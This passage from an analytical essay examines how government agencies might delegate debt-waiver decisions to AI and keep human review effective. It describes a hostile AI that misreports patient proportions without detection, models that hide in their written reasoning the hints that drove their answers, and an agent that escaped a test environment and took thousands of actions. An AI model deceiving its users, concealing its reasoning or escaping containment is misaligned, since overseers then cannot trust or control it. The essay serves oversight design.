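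So the system does worse than the caseworker without limits and better with them. It doesn't matter that nobody knows whether the system is generous or harsh. A generous system never chooses less than 0.3, so the floor doesn't affect it, and the cap doesn't affect a harsh one.

For any lean *b* up to 0.5, the best limits centred on one half are *b* and 1 − *b*, and the loss under these limits is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

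| Lean | Loss of a free system | Best limits | Loss within those limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0093 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0347 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0720 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.1173 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.1667 | 0.5 only | 0.0833 |

When the lean is small, limits hardly matter. Above a lean of about 0.34, the caseworker does better than even the limited system. At 0.4, a system without limits does worse than the flat rule, and at 0.5, the limits leave the system no choice.

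An agency usually won't know the size of the lean either. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) considers agents who all lean the same way, by amounts that the principal doesn't know. If the principal is sufficiently risk-averse, a single cap is best, whatever the possible leans and their probabilities, and the principal gains nothing by letting each agent choose from a menu of ranges. If a system leans towards claimants by either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal chances, the best single cap is about 0.71, a little stricter than the 0.75 that would suit the average lean, because squared error gives the larger lean more weight.

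#### Fewer options, or less information

When cases fall into a few distinct kinds, banning intermediate choices can work better than allowing a wide range, because it can lead a biased agent to choose correctly. Anesi and Seidmann use the example of jurors, who may compromise by convicting someone of a lesser charge when the evidence on a serious charge is unclear. Judges therefore tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the person committed that offence, which rules out the compromise. Similarly, suppose every debtor should get either a full waiver (1) or none (0). A system with a lean of 0.3 that may choose only 0 or 1 will always be right, because the 0.3 it would like to waive for an undeserving debtor is closer to 0 than to 1.

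They also show that a less expert agent can be better than an expert with the same bias. If a system that prefers to waive 0.2 more than the right share sees every file perfectly, its average loss within the best limits is 0.029. Now suppose the system can tell only whether the right share is above or below one half, and the agency lets it choose only 0.25 or 0.75. In low cases the right share averages 0.25, so the system would like to waive 0.45. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it picks 0.25, and the average loss falls to 0.021. A system that sees less has fewer chances to bias its answers. But an agency can't restrict what the system sees very much when deciding waivers, because a claimant is entitled to have someone consider her whole letter.

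### A system that might work against its purpose

So far the system has known the right answer and departed from it by a fixed amount. Suppose there is also some chance *p* that it works against its purpose and always picks the worst share allowed. Within the limits of 0.3 and 0.7, it would waive 0.7 of the debts that deserve less than half and 0.3 of the rest, for an average loss of 0.223. Without limits, it would choose 1 and 0 instead, for an average loss of 0.583.

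The limited system's expected loss is now 0.054(1 − *p*) + 0.223*p*. The system beats the caseworker only if *p* is below about 5%, and beats the flat rule only if *p* is below about 17%. A free system never beats the caseworker, and beats the flat rule only if *p* is below about 2%.

The agency can also narrow the limits as its suspicion grows. If *p* is 10%, the best limits are about 0.36 and 0.64, and the loss is 0.068. Narrowing the limits raises the threshold only from 5% to just under 6%. But compared with the flat rule, very narrow limits still help somewhat until *p* reaches about 39%. So how much distrust the agency can tolerate depends mostly on how good its officials are.

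*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this problem for an AI whose aims are either the same as its user's or exactly opposite. The AI helps decide which patients should get a risky treatment. The user knows what proportion of each group of patients needs the treatment and can check the AI's claims only against those proportions. In one example, 40% of patients need it, and the AI can see a characteristic that only those patients have. An aligned AI would identify them, but a hostile one could report that two-thirds of the other 60% need treatment, which is also 40% of all patients. The user would then treat only people who don't need it, without detecting the error.

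Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients an AI can affect by controlling the information it receives. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI is given a characteristic that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. An agency can get similar protection by giving the system 1% of the waiver files, though this also limits how much the system can help.

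As users worry more about the worst case, they should withdraw the AI's discretion one group at a time. They should start with groups in which nearly everyone or nearly nobody needs the treatment, because a simple rule already works well there, and end with the evenly split groups. Fudenberg and Liang compare the AI only with a rule for the whole group, whereas an agency also has officials who can read the file, so this order need not conflict with keeping the most contested waivers for officials.

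#### Where the probability could come from

An agency could start with a guess about how often such systems turn out badly and then update it with test results. In the earlier example of reasoning traces, a clean result reduced an assumed 10% chance of a serious fault to about 2% if the monitor caught most faults, but only to about 7% if it missed most of them. The 5% threshold lies between those two figures, so the decision could depend on the invented 10% starting figure and on the monitor's detection rate, which the agency would have to take partly on trust.

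Thousands of clean files don't solve this, because *p* is the chance that this system has a certain kind of fault, and all the files test the same system. To show by counting that fewer than 5% of similar systems work against their purpose, an agency would need about 60 separately trained systems, all known to be sound. No agency is likely to have that many. Two sensible experts could estimate *p* at 1% and 20%. In the example, the first estimate would justify limited delegation, while the second would make the flat rule a better choice than the limited system.

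The result also depends on what the fault does. Always choosing the worst answer takes as much knowledge as always choosing the best one, and most faults probably don't produce the worst answer every time. If a faulty system picked shares at random between 0.3 and 0.7, its loss would be about 0.097, and limited delegation would do better than the caseworker for any *p* below about 20%. The threshold is therefore more useful for showing what the agency needs to find out than for making the decision.

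### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI is aligned enough to trust with a decision. It considers how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the problems and options available to it. People often hire an adviser whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who likes high fees, because the adviser knows more than they do.

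Delegating every possible problem provably requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose that in one situation the principal, knowing exactly what the agent believes and values, would still prefer option A while the agent would choose B. One can then construct two plans that are identical except that, in this situation, one gives A and the other gives B. The agent picks the plan with B, so delegating the choice between the plans makes the principal worse off. An agent worth trusting with every problem can therefore have no such disagreement with the principal. The proof assumes that the principal might face any choice constructed in this way.

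An agency that delegates only one kind of decision needs much less. In their example, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and has to accept or refuse a bet on it. Her adviser always says 60% when it will rain and 40% when it won't, so he is badly underconfident. She would still do at least as well letting him decide any such bet as deciding it herself. He will refuse some bets that she would accept if she knew that his 60% meant certain rain, but she would have refused those anyway, based on her own 50% estimate. Similarly, a system that underestimates how often claimants tell the truth could still improve on an official who can't tell which claimants are truthful, as long as it handles only that kind of question.

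Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent who knows more than Alice but has different values. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it herself. Before deciding, Bob would learn one of the numbers that the box doesn't contain, but he is equally likely to value its contents at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. They conclude that Alice shouldn't let Bob decide.

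The paper's sum for Bob omits two gains, a 3 and an 8, that appear in its table of outcomes. With these included, Alice gets about 1.92 on average if Bob decides and 2.00 if she decides, so the conclusion still holds, but narrowly. If Bob shared her values, she would average 2.33 when he decides. His knowledge therefore adds 0.33 to her average, and the difference in their values reduces it by 0.42.

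Another of their examples is meant to show that a misaligned agent can be worth hiring for $50, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The box now contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so on her own Alice would leave it shut and get nothing. Bob again learns one value that isn't in the box, and he gives less weight to large sums than she does. His listed decisions would earn her about $23 on average, so she would lose $27 after paying his $50 fee. Hiring him would be worthwhile at $10, which is enough to support the general point that a misaligned agent can be worth using.

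Reach can matter more than accuracy or alignment. In a third example, Bob and Alice have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can reach two good boxes that Alice can't, and the average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.9. An agency's system might be able to reopen thousands of old refusals that nobody has time to reopen by hand. It might also be able to search claimants' social media, or chase debts that officials had sensibly left alone. A private principal can welcome any new option that has a high payoff, but an agency needs legal authority for each one.

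Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial, sometimes delegating and sometimes deciding directly, and shifting towards whichever works better. They add that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. In waiver cases, the unsuccessful trials would harm claimants.

### What the averages leave out

All these models compare average results, and an average can hide a good deal that a government ought to care about.

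#### Errors shared across all cases

In the invented example, the limited system makes smaller errors per file than the caseworker, but 70% of its errors go in the same direction. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 debts of $5,000 each, and half of the $50 million should be waived. A system that is biased towards claimants but stays within its limits waives 62% on average, which is $6 million too much. One biased the other way waives $6 million too little. If 10,000 caseworkers decided one file each and made independent errors in both directions, most of the errors would cancel out, and the total would typically be wrong by only about $125,000.

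Real caseworkers share training, instructions and managers, so their errors aren't independent. If the correlation between the errors of any two of them were only 0.1, the total would typically be wrong by about $4 million. An agency should therefore compare the system with how its offices actually decide, including their shared habits.

Shared errors can also strain hearings and appeals, which normally correct a few mistakes but may receive thousands at once if a system suddenly starts refusing valid claims everywhere. Dividing the files between two vendors' systems helps only if the systems don't share the fault, and developers who train on similar text may produce systems with similar biases.

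#### Irreversible harm

Squared error treats waiving too much and waiving too little as equally bad. Suppose instead that waiving too little is four times as bad as waiving too much by the same amount, because some claimants will lose their homes. The best flat rule then rises from 50% to 67%, and the best limits for a system with a lean of 0.3 move from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.47–0.85. The agency has to choose this weight, which is a value judgement it should make openly.

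A larger weight on harm still implies that enough savings elsewhere could outweigh it, and it ignores timing. If a doubtful refusal can wait a month for a missing document, waiting keeps both outcomes available, whereas collecting now may not. Paying the landlord later does not reverse an eviction, whereas the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can reverse a decision at a known cost.

#### Unequal burdens

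The system's average loss of 0.054 could combine a loss of 0.04 for 90% of claimants with a loss of 0.18 for the 10% who write in broken English. Those claimants would do far better under the flat rule, and better still with the caseworker. An agency should therefore compare losses separately for each group it can identify. If the system does worse than officials for one group, the agency can send that group's files to officials and still use the system for everyone else, provided it can recognise the group without making claimants wait much longer.

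#### Rights

An agency may not deny someone a legal right because the denial improves average accuracy. A claimant who meets the statutory conditions is entitled to keep the money. If the limits in the example were real, the system could never waive more than 70% of her debt, however strong her claim, so its decision in her case would be unlawful even though the cap made the system more accurate on average.

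An agency can avoid this by sending a file to an official whenever the system would go outside its limits. But in the example this raises the average loss to about 0.074. The system decides 40% of files and is off by 0.3 on each. The caseworker decides the rest with an average loss of 0.0625, so it would be better to give her every file. The limits worked before because they corrected the system's lean, and referral removes that correction. With referral, the system improves on the caseworker only if it leans by less than her typical error of 0.25. An agency that wants to respect rights therefore needs a better system than the delegation models suggest.

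### Levels of authority

These results suggest giving authority in levels, each of which needs better evidence than the one below it.

| Level | Example in waiver work | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Total the claimant's expenses and suggest an outcome | An official has time to reach her own view |
| Act reversibly | Ask for a missing bank statement, or extend a deadline | The agency bears the cost of undoing a mistake |
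| Decide within limits | Grant ordinary claims for small sums and refer the rest | The law allows it, and the system does at least as well as officials for every group checked |

The advisory level gives the system more authority than its name implies. An official who works through only 10% of files herself will approve most of what the system recommends, so the system has real authority over the outcomes. Whether the system only advises depends on how much time and independence reviewers have.

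The middle level resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent starts without asking, and the principal can stop the work later. Stopping it has drawbacks, so the principal intervenes only when the loss is large enough to justify it. An action again belongs at this level only if a mistake wouldn't do the claimant lasting harm. An unnecessary extension wouldn't, but a wrongful deduction might, so starting to recover money from a claimant doesn't belong here, even though an official could undo it in a database.

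At the deciding level, the agency has to limit how many files the system decides as well as the outcomes, following Fudenberg and Liang. If officials would need 20 working days to notice a fault and could properly redo 400 decisions, the system should decide at most 20 files a day. The agency could raise that number by detecting faults sooner, so better monitoring would justify more authority. For federal waivers this level remains hypothetical, since Congress hasn't let software exercise the Commissioner's power.

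FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* (2026) proposes a similar structure for federal agencies. It is a commentary by Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, not official guidance. He would let agencies use advisory AI widely, with ordinary privacy and accuracy checks and a person responsible for acting. "Bounded agents" could take reversible actions in a confined environment, with short-lived passwords, minimal access and a full log. "Consequential agents" could change important records, write to outsiders without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before allowing this, an agency would need an independent evaluation of the system, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a tested way to cut off its access.

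Tsipursky is mainly worried about security. He cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which an agent that had escaped from a test environment took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Many of them failed, but the agent continued until some worked. His controls suit that danger because they limit what a system can reach, whatever its goals are.

His levels are less suitable for discretion. A waiver system that only writes recommendations needs no passwords and touches no records, so it would be at his lowest level even if officials followed it in 100,000 cases. His middle level has the same weakness if officials judge reversibility by what the software can undo. The levels also describe technical permissions, not whether a statute allows the delegation.

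His most useful idea is an "authority statement" for every system that can act, listing its access and the actions it may take without approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in either. For waivers, the statement should also name the legal power involved, the kinds of claim and sums covered, the outcomes the system may choose, the daily number of files, and the cases it must refer. It should record the assumed chance of a serious fault and who estimated it. If a vendor's update or a new incident makes that estimate look too low, officials can then see which permissions depended on it.

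## Making human review effective

Each level of authority for the waiver system depends on somebody noticing when it is wrong. The advisory level works only if officials catch bad recommendations, and the daily limit on files is based on staff finding a fault within 20 working days. But people often check machines badly, and how well they do it depends largely on how the agency organises the work.

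### Four forms of review

An official can approve every decision before it takes effect, or review only those that meet some trigger, such as a large debt or a disagreement between two models. An auditor can redo a random sample of finished decisions. A claimant can also appeal, which brings in a person only after the decision.

If a reviewer must approve every decision, a person looks at each case before the agency takes any money, but perhaps only very briefly. Reviewing only flagged cases directs reviewers to cases where someone expects mistakes, but misses the mistakes nobody expected. Reviewing a random sample leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected, but gives the agency a fair estimate of how common they are.

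| Form of review | Time | Independent information | Power to depart | No penalty for departing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | Enough to read every file | The claimant's papers, read before the recommendation | Change the outcome on her own authority | Disagreeing takes no more paperwork than agreeing |
| Reviewing flagged cases | More per file, since these are harder | The reason for the flag, and facts the system didn't use | Decide afresh, or ask the claimant for more | Slow files don't count against her targets |
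| Auditing a sample | Enough to redo the decision | The file without the system's answer | Reopen the case and suspend similar ones | She doesn't report to whoever chose the system |
| Hearing an appeal | Enough to hear the claimant | The claimant's own evidence | Replace the decision | Nobody rates her by how often she upholds the agency |

Agencies can easily overlook the incentives officials have to accept a system's recommendations. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French authority that protects people's rights in their dealings with public services, cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell on this point. An official who rejects a recommendation may have to justify herself to a manager, while one who accepts it doesn't. If the decision turns out badly, following the system also looks less careless than overruling it. An agency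 could reduce this imbalance by asking officials for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. MiDAS applied rules that people had written rather than learning its own, so nobody needed to guess at its goals. It still did enormous harm because hardly anyone checked its findings.

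MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud. One rule spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned wages in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden income. MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or picked certain answers, the system recorded a finding of fraud without any official reading the file. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the sum, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that more than 20,000 people were falsely accused, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

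The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015. It reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Its full review, finished in 2017, covered 40,195 automatic findings and found that 85% were wrong. A person had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The lower rate suggests that people helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed. But a reviewer who lets through anything like that many false accusations of fraud is a weak safeguard. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

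An audit of 20 randomly chosen automatic findings in the first month would have exposed the problem, because about 17 of them would probably have been wrong.

### How well people catch mistakes

Governments have mostly assumed that reviewers will catch errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. London police, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American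 judges often err the other way by overruling software that recommends release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also thinks that nominal review does harm, because it makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame junior staff. Before an agency uses a system, he would require it to publish evidence that its reviewers improve high-stakes decisions, and to win public approval. Winning approval would be slow, but the demand for evidence is hard to dispute. Most of the research he relies on concerned predictive scores and older kinds of automation. A little of it was encouraging. For example, staff who screened child-neglect reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

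Newer experiments use language models. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

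On average the suggestions helped a lot. The control group scored 49%, and caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots scored 76%. But on the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy from 38% to about 20%. The drop was largest on the easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. Many caseworkers apparently gave up answers they would have got right alone. They also ignored good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even with a perfect chatbot. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04).

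The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment shows roughly what reviewers do without independent information. An official who reads the claimant's bank statements might do better.

Magesh and colleagues worked with eight officials in Colorado who decide unemployment claims. The officials wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers on old cases, alternating between weeks with and without a language model's help. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved the model showed no clear preference. In complex cases, the officials spent the time they had saved on editing the model's drafts.

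The trial was small, the officials were not a random sample, and the model was an adapted version of an old one, Llama-3 8B. The two officials who said that the model often suggested new topics did write better questions with it. Still, an agency that had only asked its staff for their opinions would have adopted the tool. An agency that had compared the model's drafts with those from past cases might have adopted it too, since the quality reviewers preferred the model's drafts by 54% to 31%. Only the comparison with officials working unaided over the same weeks showed that the average benefit was close to zero.

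### Why the results differ

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against other evidence, doesn't appear in every experiment. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 participants) and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three.

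This comparison between two advisers doesn't show that people resist bad advice, since a reviewer who trusts both too much will still approve wrong refusals. The second study also found that people followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever adviser gave it. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the then-recent Dutch childcare-benefit scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

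Reviewers' existing beliefs also matter. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these may well stop a mistake that surprises them but will probably approve one they would have made themselves. This is a problem for waivers, where a system trained on officials' past decisions may have learned their prejudices.

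Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment covered only people who acted on wrong information, not those who miss a problem because the system's output omits it, as an official would if a summary of the widow's letter left out her daughter's school.

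The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency therefore can't rely on an error rate from someone else's experiment and has to measure its own reviewers' error rate in their actual working conditions.

### How much time reviewers have

A hypothetical agency makes 500,000 decisions a year and has 50 reviewers, each with 1,600 hours a year to read files, or 80,000 hours in total. If the reviewers approve every decision, they can spend 9.6 minutes on each. If they review a 15% sample, or 75,000 decisions, they can spend 64 minutes on each. Spending 64 minutes on all 500,000 would take about 333 reviewers.

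The better use of reviewers' time depends on how many errors they catch. Suppose 2% of the decisions, or 10,000, are wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of errors in 9.6-minute reviews and 80% in 64-minute reviews.

- If they approve every decision, they correct 2,000 errors.
- A random 15% sample contains about 1,500 errors, of which they correct 1,200.
- If the agency flags 15% of decisions for review and half of all the errors are among them, they correct 4,000.

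Flagging does better than approving everything once the flagged files include more than a quarter of the errors, since 80% of 2,500 is 2,000. That standard isn't demanding, but an agency that doesn't know what the system has learned can't be sure of meeting it. For example, a flag for large debts would not reveal that a system treats legal representation as a sign of hardship. The agency should therefore use some of the 75,000 reviews, perhaps 10,000, on files chosen at random. These would contain about 200 errors, enough to estimate the error rate and reveal mistakes that the flags miss.

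### Planting known errors

The catch rates of 20% and 80% were guesses, but an agency can measure the real ones. Airports measure how often screeners catch weapons by using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. A benefits agency could copy old files, attach recommendations it knows are wrong, and mix the copies into reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers should know that this happens but not which files are tests, and software must stop the results from reaching any claimant.

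Suppose reviewers correct 60 of 200 planted errors, or about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. If they corrected 900 real errors over the same period, and they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 3,000 real errors in total and they missed about 2,100. Allowing for the margin of error, the total could be between about 2,500 and 3,800.

The agency also needs to plant recommendations it knows are right. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. By using both correct and incorrect suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers accepted bad suggestions and rejected good ones.

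The proportion of files with planted errors affects how well reviewers do on the test. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered images for tools, much as a baggage screener searches for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An agency that fills a single test day with errors will therefore probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. Planting one error in every hundred files is more realistic, but the agency then needs 20,000 files to plant 200 errors.

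Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. The agency can partly make up for this by having two officials separately review some of the same live files. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 of those errors are on both lists. The second official found half of the first one's errors, so if she also found half of all the errors, there were about 100. Together they found 80 and missed about 20. If the same recommendation misled both of them, they missed more than that.

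### What the law counts as real involvement

These measurements could also matter legally, because European law attaches extra conditions to decisions made solely by machine, and an agency can't avoid those conditions just by having someone sign off. Green reports that guidance on the GDPR from Europe's data protection authorities requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. The UK's regulator likewise said in 2020 that the rule still applies to a decision that someone has merely rubber-stamped.

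Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. The Act sets no minimum review time or expected rate of disagreement with the system, so a British official who approves waivers in two minutes each can't tell from the text whether her involvement is meaningful.

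French authorities call some decisions "partially automated". According to the Defender of Rights, such a decision counts as fully automated if the official consistently presses a "confirm" key without any intellectual check, because the official has not intervened. The French ban on using sensitive data then applies. An official can intervene, for example, by doing the same task as the algorithm and choosing between the two results if they differ.

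A complaint about Affelnet, the platform that allocates school places to French pupils, shows that a committee can be formally involved in a decision without reviewing it. In 2021 the platform rejected all of a girl's choices. Her parents, who knew her grades were good, asked to see the data and found a score of 0.000 for her school assessments. The regulations provided for a committee to assist the regional director who assigned places, but no one had checked this extraordinary score. The Defender of Rights concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic, and that many others probably were too.

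The report is also doubtful about university admissions, because of the number of applications. In 2018 Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and boards have about a month to rank them. Even if ten people had each spent 150 hours that month reading, they would have had about six minutes for each application.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, regards a high approval rate as one of the main signs of automation bias. But the rate alone is weak evidence, because an official who approves 98% of recommendations may be careless, or the system may be right 98% of the time. If she also catches most of the errors planted to test her, the second explanation is much more likely.

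The Defender of Rights wants binding criteria for human intervention and, if the government doesn't adopt any, suggests a test from the legal scholar Liane Huttner. Under this test, the safeguards for full automation apply if the algorithm's result is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision, whatever the official does afterwards. This would be much easier to enforce than a rule about how a reviewer thinks. But the same safeguards would apply whether an official spends an hour on a waiver recommendation or just presses "confirm", so the agency would have less reason to pay for careful review.

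### The dispute over removing reviewers

In 2026 some American officials said publicly that they couldn't keep a human in the loop for everything AI does. In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that his department no longer had the staff or contractors to do so. He would let AI agents do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a good risk management framework.

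Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Transportation Department, made a similar case in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. The department's regulator for trucks and buses handles about 500,000 inspections a year and thinks many fraudulent companies are escaping inspection. Saini wants AI agents to ask companies for documents and do other low-risk tasks because "otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor."

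Melody Bell of the Energy Department told the same conference that her office would "never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, said that its work was too complex for AI to replace people. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same summit as Rojas, also favours keeping people involved. According to FedScoop, he said that whoever gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. Kevin Walsh, a director at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that the government did not have enough oversight or ability to understand what the technology was doing.

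Saini and Swygert are partly addressing different questions. Saini wants to stop approving routine requests, while Swygert was defending people's roles, which an agency could keep without having someone approve every request. Rojas and Saini are right that reviewers' time is limited, and a reviewer with 9.6 minutes per file may do little more than sign it. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't show that a system can do without them, as Michigan found. Those who insist on keeping a human reviewer should say what the reviewer will check and how many errors the reviewer catches.

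For waivers, auditing a sample of the system's requests for missing bank statements would be enough, but an official should have time to read the whole file before any refusal. If there aren't enough officials, the refusals can wait, since recovery stays paused until the agency makes its first decision.

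## Giving reasons and allowing challenge

If an official reads the widow's whole file and still refuses her a waiver, she needs to know why and to be able to appeal to someone outside the agency who can overturn the decision. Lawyers treat both the explanation and the appeal as part of the rule of law, the ideal that officials act under known rules and answer to independent judges.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller used an imaginary king called Rex to describe eight ways to fail at making law. In one, Rex writes a code and decides his subjects' disputes by it, but keeps it secret. In others, he changes the rules too often or gives judgments that don't match his published rules. Fuller thought that a complete failure in any of the eight respects would leave people with no legal system at all.

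In "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), Joseph Raz started from the idea that law must be able to guide people's behaviour. He therefore wanted open, stable rules and independent, accessible courts that can review what officials do. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for good and bad purposes alike, so a waiver policy could satisfy the rule of law and still be very harsh.

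Discretion doesn't fit these ideals well, but an agency can come close to meeting them by publishing the standards it has, treating similar claimants alike and giving reasons. Without reasons, the widow can't tell whether officials treated her like other claimants, and a judge has little to review.

### Learned policies as unpublished rules

In 2025 two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, entered descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of them later testified that he hadn't defined the term and didn't know what the program understood by it, the Miami Herald reports. ChatGPT therefore judged the grants by whatever it had learned to associate with the term.

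*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes grants that ChatGPT flagged for the government. One was for a whaling museum that wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience. Another was for a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy, and ChatGPT's whole explanation for flagging it was "#DEI". The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Applicants could not have read the standard ChatGPT applied before they applied, and the officials using it couldn't read it either.

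A waiver system that has learned to favour claimants with a legal representative is in effect applying an unpublished rule. The Home Office also applied one from 2006, when it began secretly detaining nearly all foreign prisoners after their sentences ended, even though its published policy presumed they should go free. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that detaining people under the secret policy was unlawful.

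American law is less clear about a rule that no one wrote. Under 5 U.S.C. 552, an agency generally can't use a policy against someone if it should have published the policy and didn't. But the duty covers general policies that the agency has "formulated and adopted", and an agency could argue that it never formulated a rule that its system learned. That would be a poor excuse if the agency had chosen the system and followed its recommendations, but a court would have to read those words broadly to reject it. Some learned rules would also be unlawful even if published. If testing shows that a system favours represented claimants, the agency has to remove that preference.

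### Three things people call an explanation

When the widow asks for an explanation, the agency could give her a general account of how the system works. It might say that the system reads letters and documents, looks for signs that the claimant relied on the benefits, and agreed with a panel of officials on 95% of test files. Such an account helps voters and researchers judge the system and helps claimants know what evidence to send. But every claimant would get the same account, so she couldn't learn from it why she lost.

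A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the file that would have changed the outcome. For example, the agency might tell a claimant that it would have granted the waiver if she had sent a school contract signed after her benefits began. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell promoted such explanations in 2017, partly because testers can produce them by altering the file and running the system again, without understanding how it works internally. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for a claimant who can still send the contract. However, a lawyer's letterhead might also have changed the outcome, and an agency free to choose which counterfactual to disclose will prefer the one that makes its decision look reasonable.

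Counterfactuals can also miss the cause. A system might refuse every file without a contract and, because of a fault, every file in broken English. If the widow's file has no contract and is in broken English, changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place. A tester who changes one fact at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

A causal explanation would show what in fact produced the refusal, but researchers can't yet fully trace that in a language model.

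In *Lumba*, the judges needed to know which policy officials had applied and whether the published one would have led to the same decision. The detentions were unlawful because officials had applied the secret policy. But the published policy would also have kept the two claimants in detention, so the court awarded them only nominal damages of £1 each.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are real reasons

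A language model can write a fluent paragraph for the refusal letter that leaves out what drove the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't just being brief.

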